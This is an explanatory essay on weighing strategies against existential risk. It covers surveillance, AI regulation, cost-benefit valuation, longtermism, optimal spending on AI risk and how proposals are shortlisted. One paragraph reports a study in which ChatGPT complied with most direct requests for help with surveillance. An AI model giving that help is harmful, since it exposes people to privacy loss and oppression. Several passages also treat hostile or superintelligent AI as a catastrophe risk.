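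Enforcement would also be a large cost. If the software wrongly flagged each wearer just once a year, officers would have to handle about 22 million false alarms a day. Governments would also have to impose the system on each other, because one country without it could shelter an attacker who threatened everyone. Bostrom compares a state that refused in order to protect personal freedom to a failed state that shelters pirates. The $140 may not cover the cost of making such a state comply.

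Many of these costs would start long before any benefit. A reliable system would take years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. A dangerous discovery, however, might give only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would still make oppression more likely and calls it "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch the system on.

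Real facilities raise the same worry, because even if the government that builds one is benevolent, the next government may not be. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) discusses the Utah Data Center of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency. Reports in 2013 put the center's cost at over $1 billion and its capacity at around 10 exabytes, about twice the estimated space needed to store every word ever spoken as text.

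The most serious harm a strategy might cause is a permanent dictatorship. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) notes that mass surveillance could make extinction less likely by deterring bioterrorism and illegal nuclear programmes, but could also help a totalitarian regime suppress every revolution. It reaches no conclusion about the net effect. Bostrom also worries that a world government controlled by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

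Suppose that surveillance cut the chance of a technological catastrophe this century from 10% to 6% but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 4%. If we treat the two outcomes as equally bad and mutually exclusive, the total risk falls only from 11% to 10%. An analyst who ignored the added risk of dictatorship would calculate a budget cost of $275 billion a year for each percentage point of risk removed, but the correct budget cost would be $1.1 trillion a year. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

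Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism by removing the need for a more dangerous one during a crisis. This argument works only if a crisis project is otherwise likely. He also suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, but concedes that whether they would work in practice is a separate question.

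New technology may make surveillance even more tempting. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance, and repeats a warning that language models could make mass surveillance cheaper and more effective. Cheaper surveillance would reduce the budget but not the loss of privacy. It could also increase the collateral risk, because more governments could afford the system.

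This doesn't prove that universal surveillance would always be wrong. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that he offers a reason for surveillance, not a final verdict. If individuals really could destroy cities from home, surveillance might be justified even at a very large total cost, but the price per person is almost no help in judging whether it is.

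Measures narrower than universal surveillance would burden far fewer people. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain biology laboratories, license amateur bioengineering, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Bostrom cautions that such measures cover only some scenarios and might protect us only for a time. They do less than universal surveillance, but may well achieve more for each unit of total cost. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) wants any new approach to keep most of the benefits of liberal values and institutions, and sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" as one way to do it.

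### Why upstream measures are blunter

A measure can be narrow only if somebody can tell a dangerous use from a harmless one. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI industry into seven stages: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, supporting platforms and end users. A chip maker cannot tell whether its chips will be used to model the climate or design a weapon. A company that runs a medical chatbot knows much more about what its users are doing. Measures further upstream therefore tend to restrict more harmless uses along with the harmful ones.

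Upstream measures remain attractive because there are so few companies to watch. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, NVIDIA has 80–95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them. Checking these companies is far easier than checking millions of users, some of whom are anonymous or abroad. Moving a measure upstream usually lowers the cost of enforcement but means forgoing more benefits.

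Suppose a technology brings $100 billion a year in benefits, and two rules would reduce its risks equally. An upstream rule costs $0.1 billion to enforce but prevents 10% of the beneficial uses, so its total cost is $10.1 billion. A downstream rule costs $3 billion to enforce and mistakenly blocks 1% of those uses, for a total of $4 billion. The downstream rule is cheaper overall, though the upstream one would look 30 times cheaper in a government budget. If enforcing the downstream rule cost $12 billion, the upstream rule would be the better choice.

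This complicates the search for weak points, because many harmless activities may pass through the same step that the dangerous routes share.

A restriction's bluntness matters less when its target is harmful in any context, because there are few good uses to lose. Such cases are rare in AI. Detailed knowledge of viruses, for instance, could help somebody build a weapon or develop a vaccine. Upstream measures are also more reasonable when the law cannot reach the dangerous users. Curl and Rozenshtein still recommend strengthening defences where possible, for example through better ventilation or faster vaccine development, partly because restrictions on dangerous capabilities can also damage useful ones.

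### The least-cost avoider

Once we know where a measure should act, somebody has to be responsible for it. A principle of tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, assigns that responsibility to the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively.

Curl and Rozenshtein illustrate the difficulty with an AI system that gives plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company that deployed it could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it before acting. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have cost the least and who should have prevented the harm.

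The principle is still a useful starting point. For unpredictable failures, developers and deployers are probably best placed to invest in prevention. For deliberate misuse, the principle may point to the user, who chooses to do harm.

Liability for damages works poorly against catastrophes. The threat of a lawsuit will not deter somebody who is willing to die in the attack, and no court can compensate the victims of extinction. Society may have to place the duty to prevent harm on an upstream supplier or developer, who can act beforehand and has a reason to obey the law.

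"Least cost" must also mean least *total* cost, including costs to other people. A cloud company might be able to prevent a misuse at little cost to itself by closing a service that hospitals rely on, but it would not be the least-cost avoider if another company could block the same misuse by checking a few customers.

Who bears the costs also depends on when the law applies. If companies must prevent harm, they pay first and usually pass the expense on to customers. If the law applies only after harm occurs, victims bear the loss first and may wait years for compensation. Nielsen raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax", which would charge companies for harms they currently impose on others. He regards safety as close to a public good, which markets undersupply, and such a tax would give companies a financial reason to provide more of it.

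### The price of a 0.01% cut

In 2016, AI Impacts estimated that lowering the probability of human extinction between 2015 and 2100 by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000, would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. It chose three measures that already had cost estimates, divided each one's annual cost by its reduction in risk, and scaled the result to a 0.01-point reduction.

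| Measure | Cost per year | Cut in extinction probability (percentage points) | Cost per year for a cut of 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection and deflection | $250 million | 0.000043 | $58.1 billion |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | $1.2–3.1 trillion | 0.0088 | $1.3–3.5 trillion |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 billion | 0.0088 | $1.1–11.4 billion |

For asteroids, AI Impacts assumed one extinction-level impact every 100 million years, or a probability of 0.000086% over the period, and that detection and deflection would work half the time. Reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would take about 233 such programmes, at a total of $58.1 billion a year. This reduction is impossible, because asteroids pose less than a hundredth of that much risk, so the figure is useful only for comparing measures.

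AI Impacts considered cutting emissions enough to lower the eventual concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere from 700 to 500 parts per million. In models, this would cost 1–2% of the world's output or consumption. The economists Wagner and Weitzman estimated that it would also reduce the chance of warming by at least 6°C from 11% to 1.2%. Since such warming would not necessarily kill everyone, AI Impacts used a separate estimate that climate change has a 0.01% chance of causing something like extinction, and assumed that the cut in emissions would reduce this chance in roughly the same proportion. It assumed that geoengineering would reduce the risk by the same amount.

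The top of the range is about 3,000 times the bottom. Both ends assume the same reduction, so the gap comes entirely from the difference in cost, and part of that difference reflects what AI Impacts counted. Its figure for cutting emissions includes losses across the whole economy, while its figure for geoengineering includes only the cost of doing it. AI Impacts mentions geoengineering's collateral risk but does not price it, so the bottom of the range may be much too low.

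The assumed reduction is just as uncertain. If every case of 6°C warming led to extinction, cutting emissions would reduce the risk by 9.8 points instead of 0.0088. With the same total spending, each 0.01-point reduction would then cost only about $1.2–3.2 billion a year. AI Impacts rejects that assumption, but one judgement about how a disaster ends can change the estimated cost of reducing the risk a thousandfold.

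The estimate is also ten years old and relies on economic data from 2014. In 2022, NASA tested asteroid deflection by hitting a small asteroid, which changed its orbit. AI Impacts wanted a rough guide to the cost of reducing the risk from superintelligent AI, but none of its three measures concerns AI. Early spending in a neglected field may achieve more than these figures suggest, because they describe complete programmes, in which the last improvements are the most expensive. On the other hand, data are easier to find for measures that people already consider worthwhile, so these three may be unusually cheap. AI Impacts considers the results too approximate to rank the measures.

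### Double counting and omitted benefits

Counting the same loss twice makes a total too high. AI Impacts avoids this by reporting the annual cost of cutting emissions as either $1.5–3.1 trillion of lost GDP or $1.2–2.3 trillion of lost consumption. These figures largely measure the same loss, since most of what an economy produces is for consumption. Adding them would give $2.7–5.4 trillion and overstate the cost by more than two-thirds.

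Costs passed from one person to another are also easy to miscount. If a safety rule costs a developer $10 million and the developer raises its prices to recover the money, the total cost is still $10 million, not $20 million. A danger tax of $10 million moves money from a company to the government, which can spend it on something else, so the total cost of the tax is the expense of collecting it plus the value of any activity it discourages.

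When a foundation spends $5 million on a shelter, it gives up whatever else the money would have bought, such as a vaccine programme. We can record the cost as $5 million or as the lost vaccine programme, but not both. A displaced strategy is a separate cost only when it loses something besides the money, such as staff, public support or a chance to negotiate.

Collateral risk can also be counted twice, because effectiveness as defined here already subtracts any risks a strategy raises. If surveillance reduces one risk by 4 points and raises another by 3, we can credit it with 1 point, or credit it with 4 and list the 3 as a cost. Crediting it with 1 and then subtracting the 3 again would make it look harmful.

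Leaving out a strategy's other benefits also distorts its total cost. Small asteroids hit the Earth far more often than ones large enough to cause extinction, and most spending on asteroid defence is probably meant to prevent the smaller impacts. If preventing them were worth $200 million a year, only $50 million of the $250 million budget would count as a cost of preventing extinction, and the price of a 0.01-point cut would fall from $58.1 billion to $11.6 billion.

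Some strategies may even save money. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States spent $9.3 trillion in 2018 dollars on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and concludes that all countries together spent well over $10 trillion. Disarmament could have avoided much of this spending, although he notes that nuclear weapons may have reduced spending on conventional forces. Leaving out the savings would make disarmament look too expensive, but a full accounting also includes the decades of negotiation needed to get even part of the way.

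## How much a reduction in risk is worth

Once we have counted all of a strategy's costs, we need a *spending ceiling* to decide whether to accept them. This is the highest total cost we would accept for a given reduction in risk. Governments already set such limits for road safety and pollution using cost-benefit analysis, which expresses benefits and costs in money and supports a measure if its benefits exceed its costs.

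### The value of a statistical life

Analysts put a price on safety by finding out how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they can ask people directly or look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs.

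Suppose the average person would pay $1,000 to reduce the chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. A group of 10,000 such people would pay $10 million between them, and on average the measure would prevent one death in the group. The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is then $10 million:

VSL = amount each person would pay ÷ cut in each person's risk of death

The value of a statistical life adds up the small amounts that many people would pay to reduce their risk, without knowing which of them the measure will save. It is not the price at which any of them would agree to die. The figure depends on income. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. The same method would give a lower figure in a poorer country, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure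 of how much lives matter.

To value a measure that protects a whole population, we multiply the number of people by the VSL and by the cut in each person's risk. If 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, each have a VSL of $10 million, then cutting the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points is worth

330,000,000 × $10,000,000 × 0.001 = $3.3 trillion

or $10,000 per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts American GDP at about $85,000 per person, so this is about 12% of one year's output. It is a huge sum, but the country could pay it.

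### Why the formula fails for large risks

By the same formula, removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million per person, or $330 trillion in total. That total is nearly 12 years of American GDP, and most people could never pay their share.

The formula fails because the VSL comes from small changes in risk, which people can buy without becoming much poorer. As they give up more of their income, they have to cut more important things, so they become less willing to give up each further dollar. Splitting the reduction into a hundred small purchases would not help, because each payment leaves people with less to spend on the next.

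An example shows how quickly the error grows. Suppose that a person has to pay out of a single year's consumption of $56,000, and that the rest of that person's life is worth 180 times as much, or about $10 million. Suppose also that when consumption falls by half, each remaining dollar becomes four times as valuable, which is a standard assumption that Jones also makes. The largest share s of the year's consumption that this person would give up to remove a risk p then satisfies

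s / (1 − s) = 180 × p

| Risk removed | Value per person by the simple formula | Most the person would pay | Total for 330 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $8,500 | $2.8 trillion |
| 1% | $100,000 | $36,000 | $11.9 trillion |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $53,000 | $17.5 trillion |

The simple formula is about 17% too high for the smallest risk and 19 times too high for the largest. People could pay more if they borrowed or spread the cost over decades, but never more than everything they will have in their lifetimes. A spending ceiling based on the VSL is therefore reliable for reductions of a fraction of a percentage point, but for larger reductions we need to ask what people could afford.

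### The ordinary case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley use this kind of analysis to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their argument has four premises:

1. **The risk is substantial.** They take estimates for the next 100 years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
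2. **Useful measures are affordable.** A package that includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, work on nuclear risks and AI safety research would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
3. **The package would work well enough.** It would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. **Such a reduction is worth more than the package costs.** It would save at least 181,500 American lives on average, which they value at no less than $646 billion.

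If the government should fund measures whose benefits exceed their costs, it should fund this package.

The $646 billion is much less than the $3.3 trillion in the example above, although the reduction in risk is the same. Shulman and Thornley assume that a catastrophe kills five-ninths of Americans instead of all of them, and they use a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation gave for 2021. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted by 7% a year. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

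The third premise is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine a large number of worlds that fit what we know about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, a reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, but they do not measure the effect of any part of the package. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, so the true reduction could be more than a third smaller than they claim and they would still be right to recommend the package. If the reduction were a tenth of what they claim, the package would fail the test on those assumptions.

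The pandemic measures have firmer support because they would also help against disasters like COVID-19. By one estimate, that pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion in total. Reducing the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. The world has had about one pandemic this bad per century, so that reduction would be a fifth of the existing risk. Shulman and Thornley think this would be easy to achieve. Readers can check the calculation without estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

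### The claims of future generations

None of this counts people who might live centuries from now. Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue that these people matter most. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* introduces the debate with a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984 between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. The survivors of the first war would probably rebuild, but the second would also prevent every life that could have followed, which many longtermists consider by far the greater part of the loss.

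Shulman and Thornley object that this argument proves too much. They reason roughly that if it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth an extreme sacrifice now. A government that accepted this might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this. Most voters care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist, so no democratic government could keep such a policy in place. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments cannot use the longtermist argument to set policy.

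A longtermist can reply that a reduction in risk may be worth far more than voters would pay for it, even though their willingness to pay limits what a democratic government can do. Most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet, so they cannot vote or pay. On this view, longtermists should accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for now but press for more spending once governments have funded everything that analysis supports.

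Shulman and Thornley answer that the extra spending would achieve little, because the most promising measures against extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. They also want longtermists to commit to respecting citizens' preferences, because voters who fear longtermists will go too far may refuse to work with them at all. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay more. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges that would help survivors rebuild.

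This answer is convincing about what governments can do, but less so about how much risk would remain. It depends on the cheap measures removing most of the avoidable risk. If AI safety research reduced the risk only a little, and only a long, expensive delay in AI development would help much, the gap between the two policies could be large.

### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad's paper of the same name (2023) makes a different objection to the longtermist argument. Many longtermists believe both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that the first belief usually undermines the second rather than supports it, because a species that faces high risk every century probably has a short future to save.

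We can see why in a simple model. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, and that the risk of extinction in each century is always r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries, counting this one. At a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries, so reducing this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries. At a risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect 1,000 centuries, so the same reduction is worth a whole century, which is 200 times as much.

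Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, the risk is high now but will soon become very low. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century would again be worth 1,000 centuries. But the high risk has to end soon. If it lasted for another 20 centuries, humanity would have only about a 1% chance of surviving them, and surviving this century would be worth about 16 centuries.

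Thorstad considers this hypothesis the best way to defend the longtermist position, but finds it poorly supported. Jones cites some economic reasoning in its favor from Aschenbrenner and Trammell, whose work suggests that we may already be advanced enough to face great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend what is needed to prevent them. A richer society might then make itself safe. This shows how the dangerous period could end, but doesn't establish that it will. Thorstad's later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), argues that correcting three common errors also puts the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates.

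Thorstad's challenge does not affect the ordinary case for prevention. Shulman and Thornley calculate that people alive in 2025 would live about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035, so $517 billion of the $646 billion would remain if we counted only them. A spending ceiling based on people alive today is therefore easier to defend than one that depends on how long humanity will last. People who value the distant future can argue for a higher ceiling.

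### Optimal spending against AI risk

Jones works out how much a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In his model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The danger arrives once, after a period of T years, and the person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. The best choice is to spend on protection until another dollar would do just as much good if it were spent on consumption.

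The probability of extinction falls as spending rises, but more and more slowly, and part of it never goes away:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, N is the number of people paying and α measures how well the spending works.

In his main case, Jones assumes a risk of 1%, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, values a life at $10 million, and gives no weight to future generations. He finds that society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

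| Change from the main case | Optimal spending (share of GDP per year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP achieves 20% of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP achieves 80% of the possible reduction | 12.5% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation of today's size | 29.5% |

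Doubling the risk raises the best level of spending by only about half, because people who already give up a lot of income are less willing to give up more. The best level falls if spending becomes much more effective, because society needs less of it.

Jones's average of about 8% of GDP comes from simulations in which he drew the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and also varied the other main assumptions. In 65% of the simulations, the best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of simulations in which it was best to spend nothing fell from a third to 13%.

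These results look too high on Jones's own assumptions. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Spending that much would reduce the risk in the main case by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. The working paper appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year when it calculates the cost. If it counted the cost of all ten years, the best level of spending would be zero in the main case and in many more of the simulations.

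Spending can still be justified if the danger is greater. At an initial risk of 5%, spending the same year's GDP would reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth $125,000 per person. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although these estimates were not limited to the next decade. Even at an initial risk of 1%, spending would be justified if there were much cheaper ways to reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, so the 8% average is not a sound basis for a spending limit.

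Jones also compares AI with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. He acknowledges that there is little reason to think this was the right amount. Still, the response to the pandemic shows that a society will accept large losses to avoid a modest risk of death, at least when people can see the danger.

### A maximum tolerable risk

We can set a *maximum tolerable risk*, a level of danger that an activity must not exceed, instead of limiting what we spend to reduce the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) proposes such a limit for physics experiments.

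Kent's main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. Some people worried that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued from astronomical observations that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called the result safe. Kent multiplied their figure by the world's population of 6 billion and found that the observations alone were compatible with an average of up to 120 deaths. He doubts that anyone would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He stresses that the physicists had calculated an upper limit and that the true risk may well be zero, but he objects that they treated the limit as reassuring by itself.

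To find a better limit, Kent starts from British rules for nuclear waste, under which an accident that would kill about five people must have a probability below one in a million per year. An accident that would kill 6 billion people causes the same average number of deaths if its yearly probability is

(10⁻⁶ × 5) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

or one in a million billion. Kent considers even this too high, because a cautious society would treat one disaster that kills everyone as worse than the same number of separate deaths. He then adds future lives. If 10 billion people lived at any time for the next billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ of them, about 10 million times as many as are alive now. The limit would then be 10⁻²² per year.

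Some people argue that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent puts at up to one in 100 million per year. He replies that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

Others object that such strict limits would stop scientific progress. Kent accepts that they might delay or prevent some experiments, but thinks that further research could often greatly reduce the possible risk before an experiment is run. He also partly accepts the objection that he ignores benefits. An experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, which could justify some risk. But its supporters would then have to argue this openly and stop calling the risk negligible.

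The risk worth accepting can depend heavily on the benefits. In slides from November 2025, Jones calculates that people should accept a one-time extinction risk of 33% in return for very rapid growth from AI if additional consumption keeps its value fairly well as they get richer, but 2% or less if it loses value faster. If AI also halved death rates, people would accept about 25% even in the second case. Growiec and Prettner (2025) are more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that if the risk cannot fall to zero, society might do better not to develop the most powerful AI at all, unless the benefit of extra consumption can grow without limit.

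Kent's limit is best suited to new risks that people can still choose not to create. It would be useless as a target for humanity's total risk, because the risk from asteroids alone already exceeds it. Trying to meet it anyway would push us towards measures as extreme as banning all electrical devices, and we could test their cost only against a spending ceiling.

A regulator who sets a limit on risk also cannot know in advance how much delay it will cause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that no AI company should create more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a similar limit, which would still allow a risk of about 11% a year, around 100 trillion times Kent's figure. In Gan's scenario, the risk from the final AI model would be 57 times the limit without further safety research, so it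 must be halved almost six times. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, this takes at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to it. If the research is half as productive, it takes at least 34 months, which is longer than the 30 that Gan allows before a rival might catch up.

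## Deciding which strategies to keep

To compare a strategy with a spending ceiling, we have to estimate its effect and total cost, and nobody has time to do this properly for a hundred proposals. We therefore have to narrow a long list in stages, using quick checks to remove most proposals and saving detailed analysis for the few that remain.

### From 107 proposals to three

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) recommends ways for diplomats and international bodies to reduce existential risk. Finland's foreign ministry paid for the work, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took part. The team brainstormed ideas and gathered more at two expert meetings in 2016, where it asked participants to be creative rather than reliable. It collected 107 proposals in total.

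The team first removed duplicates and proposals that were too vague to imply any course of action, that only one particular actor could carry out, or that had little relevance to the international community. Each member then scored the remaining proposals alone, in random order, on how hard they would be to carry out, how much good they would do, and how many resources they were already receiving. The team kept the 15 proposals with the highest combined scores, along with two lower-scoring ones from categories that would otherwise have had none.

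The team then studied how each of the 17 proposals would work, how large its effect might be, how long it would take and who was already doing something similar. At this stage, four of them, including a training course for diplomats and a United Nations centre for existential risk, became parts of a broader proposal to build international attention. A proposed treaty on extreme climate change became a proposal to govern research on geoengineering. Specialists in each area helped to examine the six proposals that were left.

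| Proposal | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| International exercises for engineered pandemics | Recommended | Existing plans dealt mostly with natural outbreaks in one country or region |
| Governance of geoengineering research | Recommended | Few people were working on it, and no treaty covered it |
| International attention to existential risk | Recommended | Most other international measures need this support first |
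| World Bank fund for pandemic emergencies | Side note only | Its money was small compared with the need |
| More funding for research on existential risk | Dropped | Feedback at a workshop |
| Agreement between publishers on dangerous research | Dropped | Export controls and earlier screening might make it unnecessary |

The final three aren't necessarily equally strong, even though more than 50 researchers and policy-makers helped to choose them. The Global Priorities Project concedes that each of its ideas for building attention could succeed without leading to tangible results. It recommends them anyway, partly because persuading even one senior official to make extinction risk a personal mission could have a large effect.

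The team also admits it had not analysed the rejected proposals enough to say whether they were good or bad. Its brainstorming sessions had only begun to repeat ideas, which suggests that many good ones never reached the list. Rejection from a list like this is weak evidence against a proposal, especially for someone who isn't a diplomat.

### Two charities from about 200 ideas

In 2022, Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people launch them, made a similar selection in health security. *CE*, its post about the exercise, defines health security as anything that reduces the danger of acute public health events, including natural and engineered pandemics and antibiotic resistance. The post's author believed that nobody had published a systematic ranking of measures against any existential risk before, but the Global Priorities Project had done so five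 years earlier.

Charity Entrepreneurship's tracking spreadsheet records how the list shrank. Staff wrote down more than 200 ideas for charities and reworked them into about 150.

| Stage | Ideas left | Work on each idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked list | About 150 | Sorting into categories |
| Quick ranking | 41 | Two or three people spend 5–15 minutes each |
| Medium ranking | 10–15 | A review of the evidence lasting 30–60 minutes, expert opinions, a rough cost-effectiveness estimate and a check of how the idea might fail |

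The organisation cut a separate list of 30 to 40 technologies to between six and eight after about five hours of reading on each. It then wrote full reports on the best ideas from both lists.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022* reports that a typical round takes about 1,500 to 1,700 hours, with roughly half of that spent on the last five to ten ideas. This division is sensible as long as the early stages rarely discard the best idea. Two researchers rate each idea independently in the first ranking, which gives some protection against one person's bad guess.

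The organisation recommended two ideas. One was a campaign for governments to pay for new antibiotics by subscription, which gives companies a reason to develop them. The other was a campaign for academic guidelines to limit *dual-use* research, which could help people do harm as well as good. Staff were also excited about developing rapid tests and protective equipment, but doubted that they were the right people to start this work. They wrote full reports on reducing deforestation and on modelling the causes of antibiotic resistance, but did not recommend either idea.

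The choice of measure affected these results. Staff ranked ideas by the number of lives each would save over the next 50 years, reasoning that ideas that save many lives tend to reduce extreme risks too. According to the spreadsheet, this was expected to favour work on antibiotic resistance and count against refuges. A refuge might do most of its good by helping survivors rebuild over centuries, and nearly all of that benefit would fall outside the 50 years. The organisation had hoped to find ideas that would both reduce catastrophic risk and measurably improve health in the near term, but it ended up with one that mainly reduced risk and another that mainly improved health.

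Readers questioned the estimates behind the antibiotics campaign. Staff had assumed that campaigning would raise the chance of a particular American bill passing from 7.5% to 20%, or from 10% to 17.5% on an alternative estimate. One commenter replied that two estimates for professional lobbyists were much lower, at 2.5 and 0.05 percentage points. The staff member who made the alternative estimate called it guesswork, though it drew on case studies of other campaigns. However, the commenter also calculated that with an effect of 0.03 points, a year of healthy life would still cost only $35. The campaign could therefore be worth keeping even if the estimated effect were far too high, but a smaller error could easily reverse the ranking of two ideas with similar scores.

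We don't know how much better these choices are than quick guesses. Charity Entrepreneurship cites an estimate that using data to choose can make a person's work 3 to 10 times as effective as choosing at random, but that estimate assumes the field has reasonably good data, and health security has little. The post says the ranking seemed to work fairly well anyway, but acknowledges that this impression isn't strong evidence.

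### Nine criteria

Nine criteria cover most of the reasons for keeping or rejecting a strategy. Each comes with a question to ask and an example of a strategy that fails the criterion or may well fail it.

| Criterion | Question | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on a weak point | Which step of the causal chain does it make less likely, and how cheaply? | A space colony as protection against hostile AI |
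| Adds to what is already done | What would happen without it? | A prize for better pandemic surveillance |
| Works in time | Will it take effect before the danger arrives? | Cutting emissions only once warming is severe |
| Is affordable | Is its total cost below the spending ceiling? | Very large international stockpiles |
| Can be adopted and enforced | Who has to agree, and who will make them comply? | An international crime of risking human extinction |
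| Carries little collateral risk | Could it cause or worsen a catastrophe? | Cooling the planet with a thick layer of aerosols |
| Can be reversed | Can we stop it and undo the damage if it goes wrong? | A superintelligent AI that governs the world |
| Helps against several risks | What else does it protect us from? | Asteroid deflection |
| Has evidence | Has this, or something like it, worked before? | Government posts to represent future generations |

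The space colony fails because it doesn't block any step. Turchin notes that a colony could protect humanity from an asteroid, but that a dangerous AI could reach it through communication lines.

The Global Priorities Project dropped the surveillance prize because the field already had enough money that more would have little effect. This judgement of additionality should have its own column. Charity Entrepreneurship warns that a good idea may score low in its spreadsheet merely because somebody capable is already working on it. The low score is correct for someone who wants to found a charity, but it would mislead a donor who could fund the person already doing the work.

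Some strategies are too slow for the danger they address. Warming follows emissions by 25 to 50 years, so cutting emissions can't cool the planet quickly in an emergency. Treaties are slow too. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons made a fairly modest change to the laws of war, but came into force 12 years after a government first proposed it. We shouldn't rely on a new treaty against a danger that is five years away. A smaller version of a strategy may still be quick enough. Turchin cites plans for submarine refuges that would cost from $1 million to $100 billion and take from 5 to 30 years to prepare. The simplest versions would protect fewer people, but would be ready much sooner.

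The case against stockpiles is weaker. The Global Priorities Project was unsure whether large ones were cost-effective, and expected them to be hard to distribute fairly between countries. A cheaper design or a better estimate could justify including them again.

A strategy also has to work after people adopt it. In its estimate for the dual-use guidelines, Charity Entrepreneurship reduced the expected benefit because some researchers might move to another country or a private laboratory, or continue in secret. A rule that merely moves dangerous work to places with less supervision could increase the risk.

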